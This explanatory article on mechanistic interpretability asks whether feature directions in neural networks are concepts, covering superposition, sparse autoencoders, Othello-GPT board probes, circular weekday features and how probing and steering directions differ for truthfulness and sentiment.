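# Whether a feature direction in a neural network is a concept, and how feature directions change during training

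## What is claimed when a direction is called a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. Researchers hope such explanations will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it unclear whether present methods are good enough to do this.

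In much of this work, researchers find a direction in a network's activation space that correlates with some property of the input, such as being in Arabic script, and call it the network's concept of Arabic script. They may then use the direction to detect the concept in the network's activations, or add it to the activations to change what the network writes. Whether a direction is a concept depends on what "concept" means, and researchers have used the word in several different ways.

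### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called its activation, for every input. In a language model, it does this for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Two numbers can be drawn as an arrow, or vector, from the origin to a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, the thousands of numbers in one layer of a large model define a vector in a space of thousands of dimensions, called the activation space. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Researchers often look for feature directions there.

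A direction is an arrow of length 1. The dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how much of a direction an activation contains. The activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the direction (1, 0). Its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the activation's whole length, because the two arrows point the same way. Perpendicular arrows have a dot product of 0. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

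The obvious place to look for meaningful directions is along the axes, where each direction is a single neuron. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, report that in large language models such neurons seem rare, and that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In the residual stream there is not even a reason to expect anything of the axes. One could transform all the word vectors at the bottom of a simple model, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different axes. So researchers consider directions of every slant, and write an activation h as a sum:

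h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction of one feature, a variable that the network represents, and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The features may depend on the input in a very complicated way, and only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, is linear.

### Superposition

Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has two features, one with direction a = (1, 0) and the other with direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. If an input contains feature a with strength 2 and does not contain feature b, the activation is h = 2a = (2, 0). Reading the strength of a as the dot product of h with a gives 2, which is correct. Reading the strength of b the same way gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 although b is absent, an error called interference.

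Perpendicular directions would have avoided this problem for two features in two dimensions, but adding a third feature makes it unavoidable. If the third direction is c = (0.6, −0.8), then b + c = (1.2, 0), which is 1.2 times a. The activation (2, 0) could therefore be a at strength 2, or b and c together at strength 1.67 each. The two numbers alone don't determine which. But because features are rare, the input is more likely to contain one feature than two unrelated features that happen to have the same strength. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

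To test whether networks learn to do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones. Each network compressed a list x of made-up features into a shorter list h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + bias), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the training penalised errors on each feature in proportion to an importance set in advance. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often features were absent. When all five were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The bias and the ReLU together remove small false readings; the same network without the ReLU never represented more features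 than it had dimensions. In the example above, a threshold of 1.2 would remove the false reading of b, but it would also miss b whenever b occurs alone at a strength below 1.2.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and their overlaps can be much smaller than 0.6. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between features entering the activation linearly and a linear operation being able to recover them. If at most k out of m features are present at once, older results on compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough when the decoding may be nonlinear. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that on the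 order of k² log m neurons are enough and that nearly that many are necessary. Because this bound is logarithmic in m, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But a feature can have its own direction without a dot product being able to recover it cleanly.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in toy networks, but they said it was very unclear how much of their findings carries over to real ones. In a real network, nobody has the list of feature values, x, to compare with.

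### Where the idea came from

Researchers first assigned meanings to directions in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If this holds in general, the same vector leads from each male word to its female counterpart, so adding it to the vector for a male word gives roughly the vector for the female one.

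How well vector arithmetic solves analogies depends on the test. The standard test poses analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and takes as the answer the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with b − a + c. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on such analogies, but that the same vectors fell below 30% on BATS, a larger collection of analogies published in 2016. Only the relations and word pairs differed, so king and queen were a favourable case.

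Weaker and more careful versions of the idea followed. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed what others call the linear subspace hypothesis, that all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested this on verbal number (singular or plural) and reported that removing one such subspace from a language model's representations removed most of the information about number. Also around 2016, Alain and Bengio trained simple linear classifiers, which they called probes, a name still used today, on the intermediate layers of vision networks to see what a dot product could recover there.

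The 2022 paper on superposition made "linear representation hypothesis" a common phrase for the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools and do not test it.

### Versions of the hypothesis

The sentence from 2022 could refer to all features or only some. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version of the claim, that some or many of the features networks use are directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had read "is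 wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

Lee and colleagues shorten the strong version to "all", which makes it easier to refute. A single feature that forms a circle, as researchers have reported for the days of the week, refutes "all" but not "the vast majority". No experiment can refute the weak version, because any feature found without a direction may not be one of the "some". When readers asked about Smith's remark about good support, Smith explained it as the claim that one can often find networks representing something with a linear direction. That is probably true, but it doesn't help us judge the next direction somebody finds.

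Another distinction concerns what one can do with a direction. Using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as king and queen, Park and colleagues (2024) distinguished three claims, which Lee and colleagues restate. In the subspace version, the vector differences for all pairs that differ in the same respect point along a shared line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the activation, known as steering, changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. A common steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

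At the last layer these claims hang together, for a reason that takes one line. A language model scores each candidate next word y by the dot product of its final activation, emb(x), with a vector belonging to that word, unemb(y). To get probabilities it exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. In a ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = emb(x) · (unemb(queen) − unemb(king)).

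So the difference between two word vectors can be used to measure exactly how much the model prefers one word to the other. Park and colleagues then showed that, for a suitable choice of dot product, the subspace, measurement and intervention versions all give the same direction.

The derivation uses the output formula, which applies only to the last layer, because the layers below have no word scores for the ratio to act on. Yet experimenters have usually found probes most accurate and steering most effective in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They do show that, at any layer, adding α times a vector v to an activation raises its reading along v by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. But this concerns only the reading, and experiments are needed to tell whether the rest of the network reacts to the addition. Park and colleagues also found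 that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, but later critics discounted this because almost any two random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Finally, many supposed concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no opposite to pair them with in the way that "king" pairs with "queen".

Another difficulty with "a suitable choice of dot product" is that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this difference. Suppose we double the second coordinate of every activation and adjust the later weights to compensate. A steering vector (0.6, 0.8) must then become (0.6, 1.6) to have the same effect, while a probe (0.6, 0.8) must become (0.6, 0.4) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity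 falls from 1 to 0.81, even though the network computes exactly what it did before.

This freedom exists at the last layer, where *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to transform the activations and the word vectors together without changing any output probability. Yao and colleagues find a similar freedom inside the attention layers, which move information between tokens. That freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines measured there. Still, similar-looking arrays are not enough to extend a result about reading a concept to steering it.

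Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether "the" hypothesis is true. In their formulation, a claim must name a model, a place in the model (usually a layer), a feature and a set of data, and must then say which of two things it asserts. The first is that a representation forms: there are weights W and an offset b such that, on average over the data,

error(W · activation + b, true value of the feature) ≤ ε,

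with the tolerance ε fixed in advance. The other is that the network uses the representation: altering it by a specified intervention produces the corresponding change in the output. Suppose a probe reads off, with 2% errors, whether the subject of a sentence is plural. That would establish the formation of a representation at ε = 0.02. It would leave entirely open whether the network consults this information when it picks the verb.

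This is a clear improvement, because a test can show such a claim to be false. It also limits what we can conclude from any one success. Finding a direction for gender in the middle layer of one model, using one list of nouns, does not support any conclusion about another layer, another model or gender bias in whole sentences.

### How a dictionary finds directions

Probes and mean differences need a concept to start from, and someone has to label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders do without labels. The hope behind them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, is that crowded activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a much larger stock. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on a great many activations from one layer, and that tries to find the stock. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as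 small as possible:

z = ReLU(Eh + p)

ĥ = Dz + q = q + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix E, adds an offset p and sets negative results to zero. The result is n strengths z₁ to zₙ, where n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of h. The decoder multiplies each column dᵢ of a matrix D, called the dictionary, by its strength zᵢ, then adds up the results and an offset q to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each column together with its strength is called a latent. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. In this basic version the columns of D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

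If the dictionary contains all three directions from before, a, b and c, it can rebuild the activation (2, 0) perfectly as either 2a, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or 1.67b + 1.67c, with a penalty of 3.33λ. Training favours 2a because its penalty is smaller. This is the right answer if the network uses a, but training would also favour 2a if the network used b and c and these two often occurred together in the data. The loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards, or on any concept. A person supplies the concept later, by reading the texts on which a latent is active and naming it.

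A latent also has two directions, its encoder row and its decoder column, which need not match. For a and b alone, the encoder row (0, 1.25) returns 0 on the activation 2a and 1 on b, so it detects b without the false reading of 1.2, but its cosine similarity with b is only 0.8. The best detector of a feature differs from the feature's own direction whenever there is interference to remove, so "the direction of the latent" is ambiguous unless one specifies the encoder or the decoder.

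### Features and concepts

Here, a concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and label, and a feature is whatever variable the network represents. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably, as the survey by Lee and colleagues does openly, and this usage assumes that features are concepts.

Defining a feature without mentioning concepts has proved hard. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as well as "cat", even though it looks like a mixture. A feature could be a property that humans understand, but a protein-folding network may rely on chemical structures that nobody has understood yet. They settled for a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition is also of little practical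 use, because nobody can train the sufficiently large network to check.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the earlier account of linearity had mixed up two ideas. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, so a single direction represents it. The second is that features combine and scale linearly, so two features present together give the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature gives a longer vector. Olah now considered the second idea the important one. It allows a feature to occupy a plane or a curved surface, in which case no single direction is the feature. Olah was "not at all confident" that any of these definitions would last.

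Calling a direction a concept means asserting both the linear hypothesis and the assumption that features are humanly interpretable. Smith considers the two logically independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A network may compute with directions throughout, and many of these may mean nothing to a person. For example, a program that repeats a step keeps a counter that corresponds to no property of the program's input or output, and a network could have such variables too. Everyday concepts are also less simple than they look. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" should have its own direction.

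It is also to assert more than the formulas above contain, and there are four questions on which they are silent.

A concept may have more than one direction. A probe, a mean difference and a dictionary's decoder column may each give a direction labelled "Arabic script". For the middle layers, no theorem guarantees that these directions agree, or that a direction found with one set of texts will suit another.

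In the sum, each x stands for how much of a feature is present. But the strength a researcher measures along a direction could equally reflect the network's confidence or how typical the example is, or it could come from a different feature, like the 1.2 on b.

Calling a direction a concept can imply that it is basic rather than a sum of other directions. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary could instead list nine directions, one for each combination. Each would be easy to name, but the network would not use any of them as a basic unit.

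All the definitions assume a finished model, so they leave open whether a direction persists during training. Training changes the weights at every step. By the standard of Lee and colleagues, a copy saved halfway through is a different model, and everything has to be shown again for it. If the direction for Arabic script changes between one saved copy and the next, but the same texts still activate the new one, the concept has lasted even though its original direction has not.

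## Othello boards and days of the week: the concept chosen decides whether a direction is found

When a probe fails to find a concept, the network may have no direction for anything similar, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong concept. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart using a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, because the rules of the game determine what the network has to compute.

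### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves does not include the colours.

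Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games, each a list of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They didn't give it the rules or the board. After training, its most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

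Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at one layer. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of the squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

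### Black or white, mine or yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the current player. Linear probes for black and white were right on 62 to 75% of the squares, depending on the layer. Probes for mine and yours were right on 91% at the earliest point measured in the network and 99% in the middle.

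Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But a linear probe cannot do the translation. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. A disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign, so its colour is the product m × t. Suppose the activation contains m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for "black" then computes am + bt + k for some numbers a, b and k, and this has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

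black: a + b + k and −a − b + k

white: a − b + k and −a + b + k

The two black readings add up to 2k, and so do the two white ones. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. One hidden layer is enough, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues had probably learned to do this.

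The poor scores also fit this explanation. In the positions that Li and colleagues used, about 53% of the squares were empty, and a linear probe can easily detect whether a square is empty. A probe that got all the empty squares right and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 76%.

The rules of Othello also give a reason to expect "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that to tell whether a move is legal, a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. A network that stored colours would need one rule for black and another, with the colours swapped, for white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

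So "black" has no direction in this network that a linear probe could find, although it is as easy to name and label as "mine" and the activations determine it almost perfectly. Someone who believes in linear directions could blame the label after every failed probe, and then no failure would count against that belief. But in the Othello case, the rules suggest the new label independently of any probe, and the label also passed a further test.

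### Changing the board inside the network

The test was to change the activations so that the probe's output is a different board, then check whether the predicted moves fit that board. Each of the 1,000 test cases altered one square. Nanda and colleagues took the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the moves they had to remove or add to get the correct list. With no change to the activations, the average was 2.7 errors. The method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activation in many small steps guided by the non-linear probe, reduced this to 0.12. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer reduced it to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc, reduced it to 0.02.

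These directions therefore meet both parts of the standard that Lee and colleagues set, for this network and this game, because one can read the board from them and the network uses them to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for each square that represents whether the latest move flipped its disc. Subtracting it reduced the errors in a similar test from 1.69 to 0.49. This direction was unexpected, since a transformer doesn't build up the board one change at a time. From about the thirtieth move, the network often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probes have the whole board right. Editing the board late in the game still changes the moves as it should, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

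### Circles for days and months

In Othello, changing the label was enough to find a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that would not fit on a single direction under any label. They started from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If a feature occupies a plane, a dictionary with only two latents for it would need both active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should instead produce many latents pointing in different directions within the plane, with high cosine similarities between them. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape the resulting points formed.

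In GPT-2, one of 1,000 groups had the days of the week arranged in a circle, in order. Another had the months arranged the same way, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can turn and shift the axes so that it splits into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that never occur together. They don't count a reducible feature as two-dimensional, even if it takes up two dimensions. The latitude and longitude of places would split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. On a circle of radius 1, knowing one coordinate x leaves only two possible values for the other, √(1 − x²) and −√(1 − x²), however one turns the axes, so the two coordinates are not independent. In practice no cloud of points meets the definition exactly, so they replaced it with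 two scores. The circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of the 1,000 groups. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they had found so few other interpretable groups.

### Seven days on one axis

The table shows why one direction is not enough. It treats the seven days as points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, and lists the dot product of each day with a single direction. That direction points at Monday in the first case and is turned 12.9 degrees towards Tuesday in the second.

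| Day | Angle | Reading, direction at Monday | Reading, direction turned by 12.9° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Along the first direction, Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The second direction makes the smallest gap between any two days as large as possible. All seven readings differ, but Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart, whereas neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart. The order is also wrong, with Wednesday between Sunday and Saturday. Going one day forward lowers the reading by 0.2 from Monday and by 0.8 from Wednesday, but raises it by 0.9 from Saturday. In the plane, a turn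 of 51.4 degrees moves each day to the next.

A single direction can still be enough to tell whether the day is Monday. Along the direction that points to Monday, only Monday gives a reading above 0.8, and each of the other days has a direction that works the same way. So "is Monday" can have a direction even though "day of the week" has none.

### Whether the models use the circle

Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but got only 8 and 10 right, about what it would get by guessing, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

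They then tested whether the circle affects the answers of the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to that day's point on a circle. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so only the point's two coordinates indicated the day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token with one from a question about Thursday.

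The dictionary plane also worked, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the balance between the old and new answers nearly as much as a plane fitted to the questions did (−2.01 against −2.58, where lower is better). At layer 6, the dictionary plane reached −2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect. These results make it less likely that the fitting produced the circle.

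### What the reply "a plane is still linear" costs

An early version of the paper started a debate about whether such features are non-linear. Engels and colleagues eventually agreed with their critics that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They said their title meant only that the subspace is not one-dimensional. This fits Olah's view that what matters is that features add and scale. Yao and colleagues also find no conflict with linearity, since an invertible linear map turns lines into lines and planes into planes. But they treat lines and planes as different kinds of object, so claims about lines don't automatically apply to planes.

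The reply keeps the word "linear" but gives up "one direction, one concept". This matters for steering. The vector that takes Monday to Tuesday in the table's circle is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is longer and lies at 136 degrees. Thursday is at 154 degrees, so the vector for "one day later" has moved it back towards Wednesday. The seven vectors for "one day later" all point in different directions, unlike the shared line that Park and colleagues require of pairs such as king and queen. There is also no single strength, because an activation in the plane has both an angle and a length, and someone has to find out what each represents.

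The reply also becomes trivial if it allows enough dimensions. Any seven points lie in some flat six-dimensional space, whatever they mean and however the network arranges them. The days' fit to a plane is informative only because two is less than six, and their calendar order is more informative.

### Adding in tens

Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. It does not turn the circle through six steps, which is the method used by small networks trained only on modular arithmetic.

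The evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from one question to another. The part copied is a small subspace, at the last token of the question, that carries the result. Copying its contents at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it gets such questions right unaided. When the contents were copied from month questions into plain addition, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct in this test, although both stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

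Feucht and colleagues could read the sum from several circles at once, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. At layer 18, they traced most of the calculation to 28 neurons. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, which changed the day at its own token in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues also find the circle. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is already there after layer 18. The circle therefore seems to represent the day in the question, and later the day in the answer, but the model doesn't seem to use it to add. So a concept's most visible geometry can evidently be the wrong place to look for the calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions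 in one model, and they don't know how the model turns 14 into February.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Lee and colleagues list other curved cases, including spirals for numbers and chemical elements, and a recurrent network that codes a token's position by magnitude. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that letters of the alphabet and people's ages lie along open curves in Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted smooth curves through the average activations for each day, month, letter or age, and steered the model along them. The model's answers then passed through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line between the same end points made the answers jump between non-neighbouring values. On average, it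 also moved the output probabilities 2.8 times as far from those the model produces without steering as following the curve did.

Smooth steering suggests that the points between two days also mean something. Engels and colleagues had seen hints of this when "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation a little towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the circle really represents time between days, again mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step outside the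 plane of the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering along the curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, which Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The output now changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Gupta and colleagues think the earlier result was smooth because layer 28 is so close to the output. If so, the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. However, the steps weakened, but didn't disappear, when they excluded the words for weekdays from the output. The model also may not normally use the regions where small changes have little effect.

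This partly restores the idea of a direction for each day. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly stayed on the line from the circle's centre to one of them, but moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27% when the two days were evenly split. "Monday" then has a direction, measured from the centre, and the length along it reflects how strongly the text indicates Monday. But the centre itself moves with context. In excerpts from web pages, the preceding text shifted all seven days together, and activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. The scatter fell to 0.23 once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the shared shift for each excerpt. A dot product with a fixed Monday direction could not distinguish such a shift from a change of day. Separate states are also perhaps unsurprising when there are only seven days, and Gupta and colleagues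 have not yet tried a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

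## Truth and sentiment: one concept, several directions

Researchers get different directions for truth and for sentiment depending on how they compute the direction, which layer they take the activations from and what text came before. This happens even though each concept has only two values, true and false or positive and negative, which a single direction could represent. The days of the week, by contrast, form a cycle that doesn't fit well on a line, and a model unsurprisingly represents them in a plane.

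### The mean difference and the best probe

Suppose we have a model's activations for many true statements and many false ones, and write δ for the mean difference, true minus false. A linear probe looks for the direction w along which the readings of the two groups overlap least. The gap between the average readings is w · δ. How much the readings vary within a group depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. If both groups have the same Σ, the variance along w is wᵀΣw, and the probe should make this ratio as large as possible:

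(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting its derivative to zero gives Σw = cδ for some number c. So the best w points along Σ⁻¹δ, a direction called the linear discriminant. This is the same direction as δ if the activations vary equally in all directions, but usually they don't.

For example, if δ = (1, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], true and false statements differ on average only in the first coordinate, so the second is useless by itself. But within each group the two coordinates tend to rise together. If both are high, the first is probably high because of this shared variation, not because the statement is true. The probe corrects for this variation by subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, so it points along (1, −0.8). Its cosine similarity with δ is 1/√1.64, about 0.78.

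The gap between the groups is 1 along both (1, 0) and (1, −0.8), but the variance is 1 along the first and 0.36 along the second. If the activations are normally distributed, a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one 88% of the time with the probe and 76% of the time with δ. This percentage, called the AUROC, is a standard measure of probes, and guessing gives 50%.

When the probe is used for steering instead, a step of length 1 along it moves the activation by 0.78 in the first coordinate and by −0.62 in the second, where true and false statements don't differ on average. Whether the shift in the second coordinate matters depends on what the rest of the network does with that coordinate.

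### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

To find out which directions are best for each task, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. Each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction near the discriminant and a very large one gives δ. They needed some λ in any case, because with fewer examples than dimensions the estimated Σ has no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. In the example above τ is 1, so λ = τ gives (1, −0.4), with a cosine of 0.93 to δ, and at 10τ the cosine is already 0.997.

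Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured how much steering shifted the model towards the true answer or towards positive words. Stronger steering has more effect on everything, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

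In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probing direction was not the best steering direction. Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to δ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

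How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of δ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56% more effect than δ. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so much of it came from the choice of texts. For a third concept, whether the model can't answer a question, steering with the probe made Qwen and Gemma decline to answer about as often as steering with δ did.

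The study has some limits. Sadeghi and Becker computed all directions from the formula, and an ordinary trained probe may differ. Equal side effects on neutral sentences don't guarantee equal side effects on the questions. They also tested the truthfulness directions on the same benchmark they had derived them from. The result still shows that a direction can be good for reading without being good for steering.

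### Signals that have nothing to do with the concept

The second coordinate in the two-dimensional example is a distractor, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) define in *Navigating Neural Space* as a signal that is unrelated to the concept but that a classifier still uses to separate the groups. They studied vision networks, where one can insert a concept into an image and see what changes. For example, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, subtracted the activation without the stamp from the activation with it, and treated the difference as the true direction for that image.

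The mean difference had a higher cosine similarity with the true directions than a classifier's weights did, at every convolutional layer of one network and for three such artificial concepts. The classifier was better at identifying which images had the concept. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mean difference, because averaging the true directions over a set of images is a way of computing a mean difference.

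Pahde and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't have this problem. They retrained the network with a penalty for relying on the timestamp direction, then estimated what share of its decision still depended on the stamped part of the image. When they used the mean difference as the direction, this share fell from 62% to 26%. When they used the weights of a classifier, it fell only to between 54% and 60%, depending on which of four kinds of classifier they used. In two other networks, no method reduced the share by more than three percentage points.

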